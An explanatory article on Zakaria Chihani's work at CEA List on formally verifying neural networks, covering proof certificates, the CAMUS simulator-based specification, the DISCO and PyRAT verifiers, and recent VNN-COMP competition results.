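# Zakaria Chihani and the formal verification of neural networks

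## Chihani's career and the basics of neural network verification

Zakaria Chihani is a computer scientist at CEA List, a digital-technology institute of the French Alternative Energies and Atomic Energy Commission (CEA). He trained as a logician and now leads the AI safety work he started at the institute's Software Safety and Security Laboratory. His field is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets a stated property for every input in a defined set.

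Software helps run railway networks and nuclear power plants, the two examples in CEA-List's *Verification of neural networks*, and a malfunction there can kill people. Neural networks are now candidates for similar work in transport, energy and health. But a neural network learns its behaviour from examples, so an engineer who wants to guarantee that behaviour has no readable code to reason about. Chihani's group looks for ways to provide guarantees without such code.

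### From proof checking to AI safety

Chihani finished his doctorate at École polytechnique in November 2015, under Dale Miller, in a team at Inria Saclay, part of France's national research institute for computer science. His thesis belonged to Miller's ProofCert project, which addressed the difficulty of trusting proofs from different theorem provers, programs that search for proofs of logical statements. Each prover records its proofs in its own way, and any of them may contain a bug and report a proof of something false. A user of one prover therefore has little reason to believe another's output, and writing a translator for every pair of provers only adds more programs that might be wrong.

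The project proposed the foundational proof certificate. A prover outputs its evidence in its own format, such as a list of which earlier lines combine to give each new line. Each format also needs a short formal definition, written once, of what its evidence means in elementary logical steps. A single small checker uses both the evidence and the definition to try to rebuild the proof.

The checker can do this because it works in a focused calculus, a way of organising proofs that separates routine steps from choices, such as which assumption to use next or what to substitute for a variable. A certificate only has to help with the choices. It can leave some of them out for the checker to search for, so a shorter certificate usually takes longer to check. Neither the evidence nor the definition can add a rule of inference, so a faulty certificate cannot make the checker accept a false theorem,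 though it may make the check fail or run forever.

Chihani joined CEA in 2015 as a postdoctoral researcher on Soprano, a project on automatic solvers for program verification, and stayed at CEA afterwards. The laboratory's background suited the move into AI. CEA-List's *Responsible artificial intelligence* traces the institute's research on trust in AI back to decades of work on software safety and security. CEA describes in an internship notice how the laboratory extended that work to AI and formed a new group, AISER (Artificial Intelligence Safety, Explainability and Robustness).

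One of the group's products, the CAISAR platform, gives users a single entry point to many verifiers, the tools that try to prove a property of a network or find an input that violates it. CAISAR loosely resembles the work in Chihani's thesis, but the precedents he gives for it in *Characterizing AI Trustworthiness through Formal and Empirical Methods*, a set of slides from 2023, are Frama-C and Why3, two platforms for verifying ordinary software. CAISAR sends a query to a verifier and collects the answer, so the user still has to trust that verifier, whereas Miller and Chihani's checker removes the need to trust the prover by rechecking each proof. *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (2022) is closer to the thesis, since it concerns verifiers that produce a proof along with the verdict.

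### The French programmes

France 2030, the state's investment plan, funds much of this research. The Confiance.ai programme brought companies and research institutes together to make AI trustworthy enough for critical industrial systems. A speaker's biography in SafeAI's *Panel Discussion* gives its budget as 45 million euros. According to CEA-List's *Can artificial intelligence models be trusted?*, the institute developed its testing tool AIMOS under the programme.

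DeepGreen develops AI that runs on small, low-power devices such as sensors and wearables, without relying on a data centre. CEA leads the project with around 20 French partners from research and industry (CEA-List, *Compressorn*, 2025). Verification matters here because engineers often compress a network to fit it onto a small chip, for example by storing its weights with fewer bits. The compressed network computes a slightly different function, so a proof about the original does not automatically apply to it. Chihani's slides list these "quantized" networks among the architectures for his team to study, though under another project, SAIF.

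SAIF (Safe AI through Formal Methods) is the programme closest to Chihani's subject. It is part of a national AI research programme led jointly by CEA, Inria and the research agency CNRS, which has 73 million euros over six years according to CNRS's *Launch of an Artificial Intelligence research programme*. SAIF's kick-off slides, *Safe AI through Formal Methods* (2023), list the coordinator as "Caterina Urban (+ Zakaria Chihani)". Urban is a researcher at Inria Paris. Seven teams take part, and CEA co-leads two of the five work packages.

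SAIF's *[S]afe [AI] through [F]ormal Methods* notes that a growing number of standards require formal methods for safety-critical software, but that those methods fall short on machine learning. The kick-off slides give several reasons. Networks can have hundreds of millions of parameters, and they come in many architectures. They are also hard to specify, since it is hard to say, for example, exactly what a human in an image is. Finally, they are monolithic. Engineers can often prove ordinary software correct one component at a time, each against its own specification, and then combine the results, but a trained network rarely splits into components that have their own specifications.

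Chihani's slides assign eight SAIF tasks to his team and match them to its tools:

| Tool | What it does | SAIF tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | Proves properties of networks by computing a set certain to contain every possible output | Advanced network architectures (2.3); principled training (4.2); verification for explainability and the reverse (5.1) |
| AIMOS | Changes inputs in a known way and tests whether the outputs respond as expected | Principled synthetic data generation (1.1) |
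| CAISAR | Offers one specification language for many verifiers | Open, modular, unifying verification framework (2.1) |
| Colibri | Solves logical and arithmetic constraints | Generator-based properties (3.3); principled training (4.2) |
| PARTICUL | Learns to detect recurring parts in a dataset without labels, with a measure of confidence | Monitoring and fail-safe procedures (4.1); verification for explainability and the reverse (5.1); case-based reasoning (5.2) |

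The project was still active in April 2026, when CEA List hosted the annual project meeting. Nine members of the laboratory took part, including Chihani. The schedule published by SAIF (2026) includes talks by Sasha Cuau on certifying transformers, the architecture behind large language models, and by Jules Soria on formal explanations for image classifiers. Both subjects fall within the tasks on the 2023 list.

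### Workshops and public statements

Chihani has also helped to organise WAISE, the International Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety Engineering. It takes place alongside SAFECOMP, a conference on computer safety, and brings AI researchers together with safety engineers, certification specialists and people from industries such as aerospace and healthcare. WAISE's *Call for Contributions* (2022) lists him as one of five organisers of the Munich edition, and its *Call for Contributions* (2024) lists the same five for Florence. He was not among the four organisers of the first edition, WAISE (2018), who included Huáscar Espinoza of CEA List.

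In 2018 the organisers invited papers on the trolley problem, the weaponization of AI and the alignment of values and goals. By 2024 they had dropped those topics and added "formal methods for trustworthy AI" and the use of generative AI in engineering safety-critical systems. Reward hacking, in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, appears in all three calls.

Two neighbouring workshops with similar names, SafeAI and AISafety, meet at the large general AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI respectively. Both consider ethical and long-term questions together with engineering. Neither *The AAAI-2023 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (SafeAI-2023)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2023) nor *The IJCAI-24 Workshop on Artificial Intelligence Safety (AISafety2024)* (Pedroza, Huang and colleagues, 2024) lists Chihani among the organisers. However, dblp, a computer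 science bibliography, lists him as one of eight authors of a 2023 SafeAI paper on assessing the trustworthiness of AI.

He seems to have published no essay or long interview about AI safety, and he wrote most of his research with others, so the 2023 slides, which carry only his name, are probably the best guide to how he sees the field. In them he makes much the same case for four of the five tools, that the method behind each already has a track record in conventional software, often critical software, and that the team is adapting it to machine learning. The title refers to "formal and empirical methods", so the approach covers testing as well as proof. Safety in the slides means the reliability of a component in a larger system, and he does not discuss AI systems that pursue goals of their own.

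### What a verifier has to prove

A verifier treats a neural network as a function f that turns one list of numbers into another. Bollig (2026) describes this function as a series of layers in the lecture notes *Verification of Neural Networks*. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero.

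The verification problem then has this form:

*for all x in X, P(x) implies Q(f(x), x)*

X is the set of possible inputs. P is the condition that selects the inputs the user cares about, and Q is the condition that the output must meet, which may depend on the input. An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample.

One of Bollig's examples is small enough to check by hand. It has two inputs and three ReLU neurons:

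*f(x₁, x₂) = 0.24·ReLU(0.33x₁ + 0.2x₂) + 0.84·ReLU(−0.1x₁ + 1.13x₂) + 0.97·ReLU(1.03x₁ − 1.03x₂) + 0.07*

Suppose the output must never fall below the larger of the two inputs. The network returns 3.049 for the input (3, 2) and 9.026 for (4, 9), so both tests pass. It returns 92.79 for (4, 93), which violates the property. More tests would have been more likely to reveal this failure, but any number of tests covers only finitely many points, and passing them all doesn't prove that the property holds for other inputs.

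Now let P restrict both inputs to the range from 0 to 9. The property is true on that square, and we can prove it. Each ReLU either passes its value through or returns zero, and once we fix which ones do which, the network is a linear formula. Only three combinations can occur on the square. When x₂ is the larger input, the output minus x₂ equals 0.07 − 0.0048x₁ − 0.0028x₂, which is never less than 0.0016. The other two combinations give different formulas, which also stay positive. These three calculations prove the property for all of the infinitely many inputs in the square. The proof doesn't apply outside the square, and the property already fails at (10, 10), where the network returns 9.994.

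A network with n ReLU neurons can have up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Good tools rule out most of them quickly, but no known method avoids exponential growth in every case. Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that the problem is NP-complete for ReLU networks, which puts the search for a counterexample among the hardest problems whose solutions are easy to check. The idea is to encode a logic formula as a network, with one input between 0 and 1 for each true-or-false variable. The expression x − ReLU(2x − 1) equals zero only when x is exactly 0 or 1, so requiring it to be zero for every input forces each variable to be false or true. A few more ReLUs can compute "or" and "and". The network can then reach a chosen output exactly when some assignment makes the formula true. A fast, exact verifier could therefore solve all such formulas quickly, and most computer scientists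 doubt that any program can.

Tool builders therefore have to decide what to give up. A verifier is sound if it never declares a false property proved. It is complete if, given enough time, it always settles whether the property holds. Going through every combination of ReLUs is both sound and complete, at least with exact arithmetic, but it may take far too long. Abstract interpretation takes less computation. The tool computes a set that is certain to contain all possible outputs and checks the property on that set. If the property holds there, it holds for the real outputs, so the method is sound. But the set may also include outputs that the network never produces. In the small example, a crude version that bounds each neuron separately shows only that the output is at least 0.07 on the square. This does not prove that the output is at least x₁, so the tool has to return "unknown" even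 though the property holds.

### Local robustness and ACAS Xu

None of this helps without a Q worth proving. As Bollig points out, writing down mathematically when a picture shows a dog is extremely hard, and anyone who managed it would probably have no more need of the network. Researchers often turn to properties that avoid the question, and the most common is local robustness: the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of one given input. For a classifier and a given image x₀,

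*for all x, if ‖x − x₀‖∞ ≤ ε, then argmax f(x) = argmax f(x₀)*

Here ‖x − x₀‖∞ is the largest change to any single pixel value, ε is the largest change allowed, and argmax picks the label with the highest score. The property rules out adversarial examples within that distance, which are inputs changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to switch the network's answer. The answer can still be wrong, because a network that labels a photograph of a dog and every nearby image "cat" is robust at that point. The proof covers only one image and its close neighbours, so each new photograph needs its own proof.

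Collision avoidance for drones allows much more meaningful properties, which is one reason ACAS Xu became a standard test for verifiers. It is a set of 45 small networks that replace a large lookup table of manoeuvres. Each network takes five numbers: the distance and direction to the other aircraft, its heading relative to the drone's, and the speeds of the two aircraft. It returns a score for each of five advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system follows the advisory with the lowest score. The designers trained one network for each combination of five previous advisories and nine values for the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

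One widely used property concerns an intruder that is nearly straight ahead and coming towards the drone. P is the condition that the intruder is between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, within 0.06 radians of dead ahead and on an almost opposite heading, with both aircraft flying at more than about 960 feet per second. Q is the requirement that "clear of conflict" must not have the lowest score. An engineer can read this and judge whether it is the right property to check. Proving it is harder, because each network has 300 ReLU neurons and so up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive neurons. Researchers have also used these networks to learn verification. Durand spent an internship verifying them by abstract interpretation before starting a doctorate at CEA List, co-supervised by Chihani and Urban.

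The property is easy to state because every input is a physical quantity. A camera, by contrast, supplies only pixels, and no range of pixel values corresponds to "an aircraft straight ahead".

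## Specifying what a vision network must recognise

A carmaker would like to guarantee that a vision network detects every pedestrian. A verifier would need a formal statement beginning "for every image x that contains a pedestrian", but nobody can define that condition mathematically. The required output is just as hard to specify, because it depends on where the pedestrians are in each image.

Most researchers had verified only local robustness, or networks such as ACAS Xu that take physical quantities instead of pixels. In *CAMUS* (Certifying Autonomous deep Models Using Simulators), Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues (2019) proposed describing a vision network's input images by how a simulator produces them. Julien Girard-Satabin was a doctoral student at CEA List and Inria, and the other two authors, Guillaume Charpiat and Marc Schoenauer, worked at Inria.

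### Stating the property over a simulator's settings

The car industry already uses simulators to produce training and test images. A simulator is a function g that takes a list of settings s and returns an image g(s). The settings include the number and positions of the pedestrians, the shape of the road and the weather, and a realistic simulator may need thousands or even millions of them. Anyone who has s knows what the image shows. CAMUS therefore states the property over settings instead of images:

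*for all s in S, Φ(s, f(g(s)))*

S is the set of all possible settings, f is the network, and Φ is the requirement. "Every pedestrian is detected" can then be checked by comparing the pedestrians listed in a setting s with the network's output. A pedestrian is defined as whatever pattern of pixels g produces when s contains one.

The next step splits f into two parts. Perception, p, takes the image and estimates the settings that produced it. Reasoning, r, takes that estimate and chooses a driving command. Ideally, perception recovers the settings exactly:

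*for all s in S, p(g(s)) = s*

This is a lot to ask of a network, and r can usually cope with small errors, so a relaxed property allows an error of up to ε:

*for all s in S, ‖s − p(g(s))‖ ≤ ε*

The user can also ignore settings that are irrelevant to driving, such as image noise, and have p return only the number of pedestrians and their positions.

The relaxed property allows different settings s and t to give the same image only if they are at most 2ε apart, because p returns the same estimate for both and that estimate must be within ε of each. Girard-Satabin and colleagues say that the property doesn't require different settings to give different images, but this is true only within that limit. For example, a pedestrian completely hidden behind a van changes the number of pedestrians by one without changing the image, so no network can meet the property with ε below one half. The user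 has to exclude such scenes from S or ask p to report only visible pedestrians.

The property of p mentions no traffic rule. Rules matter only for r, whose property we can write as

*for all s in S, and all s′ with ‖s − s′‖ ≤ ε, Ψ(s, r(s′))*

where Ψ might require the car to brake if a pedestrian is closer than some distance. If both properties hold, the whole system obeys the rule on every image the simulator can produce, because p's estimate is always one of the s′ that the proof about r covers. When the driving rules change, engineers write a new Ψ, adapt r and prove its property again, but the proof about p still stands. Proving r again should also be the easier job, since r takes a short list of meaningful numbers, much as ACAS Xu does.

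Girard-Satabin and colleagues acknowledge that a single network trained to go straight from pixels to commands can be much more efficient than a split one, and that their design might look like a step back. They argue that programmers of critical software already accept similar restrictions, such as a ban on unbounded loops, because restricted programs are easier to prove safe.

### The toy experiment

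The experiment is much simpler than a driving simulator. Images are black and white and measure N × N pixels, and an obstacle is a single white pixel. A Python script serves as the simulator, drawing each image from the number and positions of the obstacles. The bottom half of the image is the danger zone. The network should output "change direction" if at least one obstacle lies there and "no change" otherwise. It has two hidden layers. The first has half as many neurons as the image has pixels, and the second has a quarter as many.

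Even this problem soon becomes too large to test exhaustively. The paper's sample pictures are 9 × 9, and there are 2⁸¹ images of that size, or about 2.4 × 10²⁴. A computer that checked a billion images a second would need about 77 million years.

An SMT solver is a program that decides whether any values of the variables make a logical formula with arithmetic true, so it can cover all the images without listing them. To use one, Girard-Satabin and colleagues wrote ONNX2SMT, which translates networks into SMT-LIB, the solvers' standard language. It reads networks in ONNX, a common file format that describes them as graphs of operations. SMT-LIB has no built-in type for the multi-dimensional arrays that networks use, so the translator writes out the calculation one number at a time, with each weight as an exact fraction. The formula uses exact arithmetic, while a running network rounds its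 results, so the proof applies to a slightly idealised network.

The user then adds three conditions by hand: every pixel is 0 or 1, at least one pixel in the danger zone is 1, and the network fails to answer "change direction". Any solution is an image with an obstacle that the network misses. If the solver shows that no solution exists, the network never misses an obstacle in the danger zone. A similar query about images with an empty danger zone could rule out false alarms.

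The 2019 version describes the set-up but leaves the results for later. Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and colleagues gave them when they published *CAMUS* at the European Conference on Artificial Intelligence in 2020. They ran four solvers on three image sizes, with a limit of one hour:

| Solver | 3 × 3 | 5 × 5 | 7 × 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| z3 | 0.04 s | 30.2 s | 434 s |
| CVC4 | 0.08 s | 61.2 s | timeout |
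| Yices | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| Colibri | "unknown" | timeout | timeout |

Only z3 proved all three networks correct, and Colibri, one of the tools on Chihani's 2023 list, proved none. The paper concludes that the networks never miss an obstacle and reports no separate result for false alarms.

It isn't entirely clear how many images the largest proof covers. The text and the printed part of the formula allow every pixel to be 0 or 1, which gives 2⁴⁹ images of 7 × 7 pixels, about 5.6 × 10¹⁴. Checking them at a million a second would take about 18 years. But the authors also give the total number of possible samples as 19,650, which is exactly the number of 7 × 7 images with at most three obstacles. A computer could test that many in a moment, so the proof would add nothing. The larger number seems more likely, since the only constraint the authors use to describe the set of images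 is that each pixel is 0 or 1.

There seems to be no published proof for 9 × 9 images. LRI's project page, *Formal proofs of neural networks trained with simulators*, lists the same three sizes as proved and larger images as "in progress".

In June 2020 three of the four authors, Girard-Satabin, Charpiat and Chihani, also taught a tutorial on the subject at PFIA, a French AI conference. In *Vérification formelle de réseaux de neurones profonds*, they asked whether, given a specification, one can prove that a network will never make a mistake. CAMUS is mainly about where the specification comes from, and its toy experiment hardly tests that, because an obstacle in it is a white pixel by definition and anyone can write the property directly over pixels. The authors acknowledge that this made the split between perception and reasoning unnecessary. The experiment shows that the translator and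 one of the solvers work on small networks, but it does not include a proof that has to reason about a simulator.

### The simulator and the road

To prove anything about p(g(s)), a solver needs a formula for g as well as for p. In the toy problem, one line per pixel is enough to describe g. A driving simulator is a large graphics program, so ONNX2SMT, which translates only neural networks, can't produce its formula. Girard-Satabin and colleagues call the description of g a key problem and leave it to future work, suggesting a special language for describing scenes and simulators. The description would have to be detailed enough for the solver to exploit the simulator's inner workings, and it would make an already hard problem larger. CEA List's *Trusted AI* (2020) named validation on a full-scale system as the next stage.

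Even if someone did all this, the proof would apply only to the simulator's images, not to the road. The paper mentions a crash that killed the driver of a partially self-driving car after the car failed to distinguish a white truck from a bright sky. Few test designers would have thought of that combination. A proof over all settings would include it, but only if the simulator can draw white trucks and bright skies and gets the glare right.

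Girard-Satabin and colleagues accept this limit and claim only that the toy network never misses an obstacle "at least for inputs generable by the simulator". They ask that the simulated images be realistic and cover sufficiently diverse situations. Nobody can state either condition as a formula without defining a plausible image, which was the original problem, so CAMUS moves the difficulty from specifying the property to choosing the simulator.

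This is still progress, because manufacturers already test cars in simulators, and a proof covers every scene that a given simulator can produce, not just those that someone ran. The authors also suggest proving the same perception network against several simulators, which need to share only the settings that matter, such as the pedestrians' positions. That would guard against the quirks of one simulator, but not against omissions common to all of them.

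### DISCO

Girard-Satabin's doctoral thesis, *Verification and validation of Machine Learning techniques* (2021), which Chihani co-supervised, names three obstacles to verifying neural networks. One is the lack of a formal specification for inputs, which CAMUS addresses. Another is the lack of a common representation for networks, which a prototype platform called ISAIEH addresses. The third is the exponential number of ways in which ReLU neurons can be active or inactive. Girard-Satabin, Varasse and colleagues, including Chihani, proposed an algorithm for this problem in *DISCO Verification* (2021).

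DISCO divides the input space into regions in which every ReLU stays either active or inactive, so the network is linear in each region. The hand proof for the small network in the previous section used three of these regions. DISCO finds such regions by going through the network one neuron at a time. It uses a solver to check whether the neuron can be active and whether it can be inactive, given the choices already made for earlier neurons. If only one is possible, DISCO records it and moves on. If both are possible, it copies the problem and follows each case separately, on different processors if available. Once it has listed all the regions that inputs can reach, it checks the property on each one. The method is sound and complete, and the list can be reused for other properties of the same network.

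On the toy problem from CAMUS, DISCO cut the total time for 5 × 5 images from 132 seconds to about 25. For 7 × 7 images, z3 alone failed to finish in 10,000 seconds, while DISCO took about 1,400. These times don't fit well with the earlier paper, in which z3 needed only 434 seconds for a 7 × 7 network. The DISCO experiment checked for false alarms as well as missed obstacles and may have used different networks, so the speed-up is meaningful only within that experiment.

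The other test used networks trained to multiply several numbers, with a linear programming solver in place of z3. DISCO was slower for all 25 networks when the time to find the regions is included. In the longest run, a check that took 0.2 seconds without DISCO took 620 seconds with it. The authors suggest that these networks had too few regions for the splitting to save time.

They also counted the regions and found that most networks had ten to a hundred times fewer than a known theoretical bound allows, though the number still seemed to grow exponentially with the number of neurons. In some networks, a few regions contained almost 70% of 10,000 random inputs. A tool could check those regions first and give a partial guarantee when a full proof takes too long. Researchers are still looking for better cuts. In *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, Hjort and Rezine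 (2026) split the input space along arbitrary hyperplanes instead of one input variable at a time.

### Larger systems in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since verified vision systems on larger and more realistic images, mostly by replacing the simulator with a neural network that imitates it. Existing verifiers can analyse neural networks, so researchers do not have to translate a graphics program into a formula.

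Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, applied this to emergency braking. A car approaches a stationary obstacle, one network estimates the distance from a 32 × 32 camera image, and another decides how hard to brake. The images come from CARLA, one of the simulators the CAMUS paper gave as examples. The property to prove is that the car stops in time, so the proof has to follow the car over many steps. The researchers divided the possible starting distances and speeds into 10,000 cells and tried to prove the property for each cell and every image that the imitation network could generate.

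With greyscale images, they settled every cell in 1,043 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip. The car always stops in time in 6,536 cells, and in each of the other 3,464 they found a case where it does not. An earlier method by Feiyang Cai and colleagues had left 38% of the cells undecided. For colour images, they built a new imitation network with extra inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, and settled over 80% of the cells in 550 hours.

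A colour image of this kind has 3,072 values, compared with 49 pixels in the largest CAMUS proof. However, the proof is one step further removed from real roads, because it covers a network that imitates the CARLA simulator, which itself imitates the road. Akinwande and colleagues measured how closely the generated images match CARLA's, but they stress that no formal guarantee connects the two. More accurate distance estimation also made verification harder. In ten hours the researchers could verify 120 cells with a simple distance-estimating network, but only 10 with one that was more than twice as accurate.

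In *Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models*, Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry (2026) derived g from the geometry of a camera looking at a flat object of known shape, instead of learning it. Their example is a stop sign, which they describe with eight polygons. They trained a network to estimate the camera's position and orientation with a guaranteed maximum error. This guarantee is CAMUS's relaxed property, with the camera's pose as s. It holds only if the sign is fully visible and the image differs from the ideal one by at most a set amount of pixel noise. It also excludes orientations that look the same but are too far apart, which present the same difficulty as the pedestrian behind the van. On real images of a traffic sign, the estimates stayed within the guaranteed error. The method needs an exact description of the object, which exists for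 a stop sign but not for a pedestrian.

More general scenes need a more general g. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) presents a method for bounding what a camera could see from any position in a given range, in 3D scenes made of many small translucent blobs. Such scenes can look realistic, but each models one particular place.

A system can also be analysed without proving its perception correct. Păsăreanu (2025), in *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception*, measures how often a perception network errs on a dataset for each environmental condition, and uses those error rates to bound the probability that the whole system fails. This method works with large networks, including ones that guide aircraft along taxiways, and needs no formula for a simulator. But the bound depends on the quality of the datasets, and the method allows for some failures,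 whereas CAMUS aims to exclude them all.

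## Proof and testing with PyRAT and AIMOS

Chihani's group has developed PyRAT for proving properties of a network and AIMOS for testing networks when a proof isn't feasible. The solvers in the CAMUS experiment had difficulty even with images of 7 × 7 pixels. PyRAT can handle much larger networks because it uses abstract interpretation, which is faster but sometimes returns "unknown".

CEA has developed PyRAT since 2019. *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall, 2024) is the main description of the tool. Chihani is not a listed author, but he presented PyRAT as part of his team's research in his 2023 slides and co-wrote two papers about it published in 2026.

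### Boxes and zonotopes

Suppose a network computes x − x, where x can be anything from 0 to 1. The result is always 0. The simplest way to bound it is with a box, which keeps only a lower and an upper limit for each value. Because the box doesn't record that both terms are the same x, it treats them as two separate numbers in [0, 1]. Their difference can be as low as 0 − 1 = −1 and as high as 1 − 0 = 1, so the box gives [−1, 1], which contains the true result but is far too wide.

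A zonotope does record it. It writes every value as a centre plus multiples of shared unknowns, called noise symbols, each of which lies between −1 and 1. Here x becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε, and the subtraction gives

*(0.5 + 0.5ε) − (0.5 + 0.5ε) = 0*

Zonotopes handle weighted sums exactly, and these make up most of a network. ReLU is harder. If its input x always has the same sign, the zonotope is still exact. If x can range from a negative number l to a positive number u, PyRAT encloses the function between two parallel lines:

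*ax ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ ax + b, with a = u/(u − l) and b = −ul/(u − l)*

A new noise symbol represents the position between the lines. A large network can add so many of these symbols that the analysis slows down, so PyRAT can merge some of them, which widens the result.

PyRAT can fail to prove a true property, as the network f(x) = x − ReLU(x) shows. For x between −1 and 1, the network returns x when x is negative and 0 otherwise, so its output is never positive. Both a and b equal 0.5, and the zonotope for the output is 0.5x − 0.25 − 0.25ε₂, which ranges from −1 to 0.5. The values above 0 come only from the gap between the two lines, but PyRAT can't determine this from the range alone. It also can't report the property as false without an input that violates it, so with this zonotope it returns "unknown".

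### Splitting the problem

Branch and bound remedies this by dividing the problem into smaller ones and analysing each separately. In the example, we can cut the range of x at 0. On the left half ReLU returns 0, so the output is x, which is never positive. On the right half ReLU returns x, so the output is x − x, and the zonotope gives exactly 0. The property holds on both halves and therefore on the whole range. Boxes would still fail on the right half, for the reason given above.

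PyRAT can split either the inputs or the neurons. To split inputs, it cuts the range of one input into equal parts and analyses each part in turn. It cuts again wherever the answer is "unknown", until it has proved the property on every part or found a counterexample. This works well for ACAS Xu, which has five inputs, but badly for images, because an analysis may become precise only after cuts along many pixels, and the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of pixels cut.

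For larger ReLU networks, PyRAT instead picks a neuron whose input could have either sign and analyses the network once for each case. One split can constrain many pixels together. With unlimited time, this method always proves or disproves the property, because splitting eventually makes every ReLU linear. DISCO, the algorithm in the previous section, also separates these cases, but it lists all the reachable regions before it checks the property, whereas PyRAT splits only where a cruder analysis has failed.

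The choice of cut matters a great deal. For inputs, PyRAT uses the ReCIPH heuristic, by Serge Durand, Augustin Lemesle, Chihani, Caterina Urban and François Terrier (2022), which favours inputs with a wide range and a strong influence on the property. The zonotope's coefficients linking each output to each input already give an estimate of that influence. The rule for neurons is similar but ignores how fixing one neuron affects later ones, a problem Lemesle and colleagues leave for future work.

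More precise sets can also make a cut unnecessary. A constrained zonotope adds the constraints ReLU(x) ≥ 0 and ReLU(x) ≥ x, and the second alone proves that x − ReLU(x) is at most 0. Finding the bounds of such a set takes longer because it requires solving an optimisation problem. PyRAT solves it in a form where every candidate solution gives a valid bound, so it can stop early and still be sound.

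Many properties compare two outputs, such as the scores of two labels, and the shared symbols help with these too. In one of the paper's examples, the outputs are y₀ = 3ε₀ + 2ε₁ − 2 and y₁ = ε₀ + 2ε₁, and the property is y₀ ≤ y₁. Their separate ranges, [−7, 3] and [−3, 3], overlap, so they are not enough to prove the property. PyRAT adds a layer to the network that computes the difference, y₀ − y₁ = 2ε₀ − 2, which is never above 0, so the property holds.

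Rounding errors could still invalidate a proof, because computers store most numbers only approximately. PyRAT guards against this by rounding lower limits down and upper limits up, but it can do so only on an ordinary processor, not on the graphics processors (GPUs) that large networks often need.

### Industrial uses

The lookup table that the ACAS Xu networks replace serves as a nearly complete specification, which is unusual. In a collaboration with Airbus, engineers used PyRAT to check where compressed ACAS Xu networks, which use 8-bit integers, make the same decisions as the table. The resulting system uses a network where PyRAT has proved agreement and the table everywhere else. An incomplete proof is therefore still useful, because using the table in the unproved regions takes more memory but doesn't make the system less safe.

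PyRAT has also verified safety properties of networks that detect broken mooring lines, in work with the engineering company Technip Energies. Under Confiance.ai, it proved local robustness, one image at a time, for classifiers with inputs of up to 224 × 224 pixels and three colour channels.

### PyRAT in competition

VNN-COMP, the yearly international competition for neural network verifiers, allows a comparison with other tools. The organisers run every tool on cloud machines of equal cost. A tool earns 10 points for a correct proof or counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong answer and gets nothing for answering "unknown" or running out of time. A guess therefore gains points on average only if it has a better than 94% chance of being right. The organisers then scale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark scores 100.

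PyRAT came third in 2023 and second in 2024. It was third of seven in 2025, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, behind α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT. In July 2026, in Lisbon, it was third of thirteen. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, give these scores for the main track, where the maximum was 2,400:

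| Tool | Score | Problems settled, of 3,373 | Answers counted as incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,344.0 | 3,164 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2,278.6 | 3,108 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1,813.6 | 2,679 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,725.5 | 2,637 | 94 |

Vibecheck, the newcomer in second place, is largely the work of Claude Code, Anthropic's AI programming agent, which Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University used to build it in two months. PyRAT came third because its answers were more reliable than those of NeuralSAT, which would have finished ahead of it without the penalties for wrong answers.

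PyRAT's clean record is good evidence that it is reliable, but it doesn't establish that every proof is correct. The organisers can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but they have no such check for a proof, which normally stands unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. On one benchmark of vision transformers, the tool ACT reported proofs for all 200 problems, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. The benchmark's designers had removed images with known counterexamples, so a false proof there would be hard to detect. PyRAT also moved from a machine without a GPU in 2025 to one with a GPU in 2026, so some of its latest proofs may lack the protection against rounding errors.

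In the longer term, Ladner and colleagues aim to require tools to output proofs that independent programs could check. Chihani took this approach to theorem provers in his thesis.

### The limits of scale

The largest network in the 2026 competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Language models are far larger. Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16.

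Parameter counts are only a rough guide to difficulty, as the results on five of the benchmarks show:

| Benchmark | Parameters per network | Problems | Settled by PyRAT | Settled by α,β-CROWN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGGNet16 (images) | 138 million | 18 | 15 | 18 |
| TinyImageNet (images) | 3.6 million | 200 | 110 | 177 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 200 | 70 | 123 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 186 | 186 |
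| Stability of a drone controller | 275 | 80 | 8 | 80 |

PyRAT did well on the largest network and badly on the smallest, partly because some of the VGGNet16 problems allow only a single pixel to change, which leaves little to analyse. The designers of the TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, by contrast, removed problems that a basic method could already prove. Architecture also matters, because transformers multiply values that all depend on the input, and such products are harder to bound than weighted sums. The transformers in the competition had two or three layers, and their designers had simplified them to make verification possible.

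When researchers first checked the ten ACAS Xu properties in 2017, some runs took days and others never finished. PyRAT now settles all 186 problems within a limit of 116 seconds each, proving 139 and finding counterexamples for the other 47.

One benchmark, safeNLP, concerns language and includes the task of recognising when a user asks a chatbot whether it is human. The designers generated rephrasings of a sentence, used a language model to turn each one into a list of 30 numbers, and drew the smallest box around those lists. The verifier must prove that a small classifier gives the right label everywhere in the box. PyRAT settled 1,047 of the 1,080 problems, but the classifier has only about 4,000 parameters. A proof does not cover the language model that produced the numbers, and a new rephrasing may fall outside the box.

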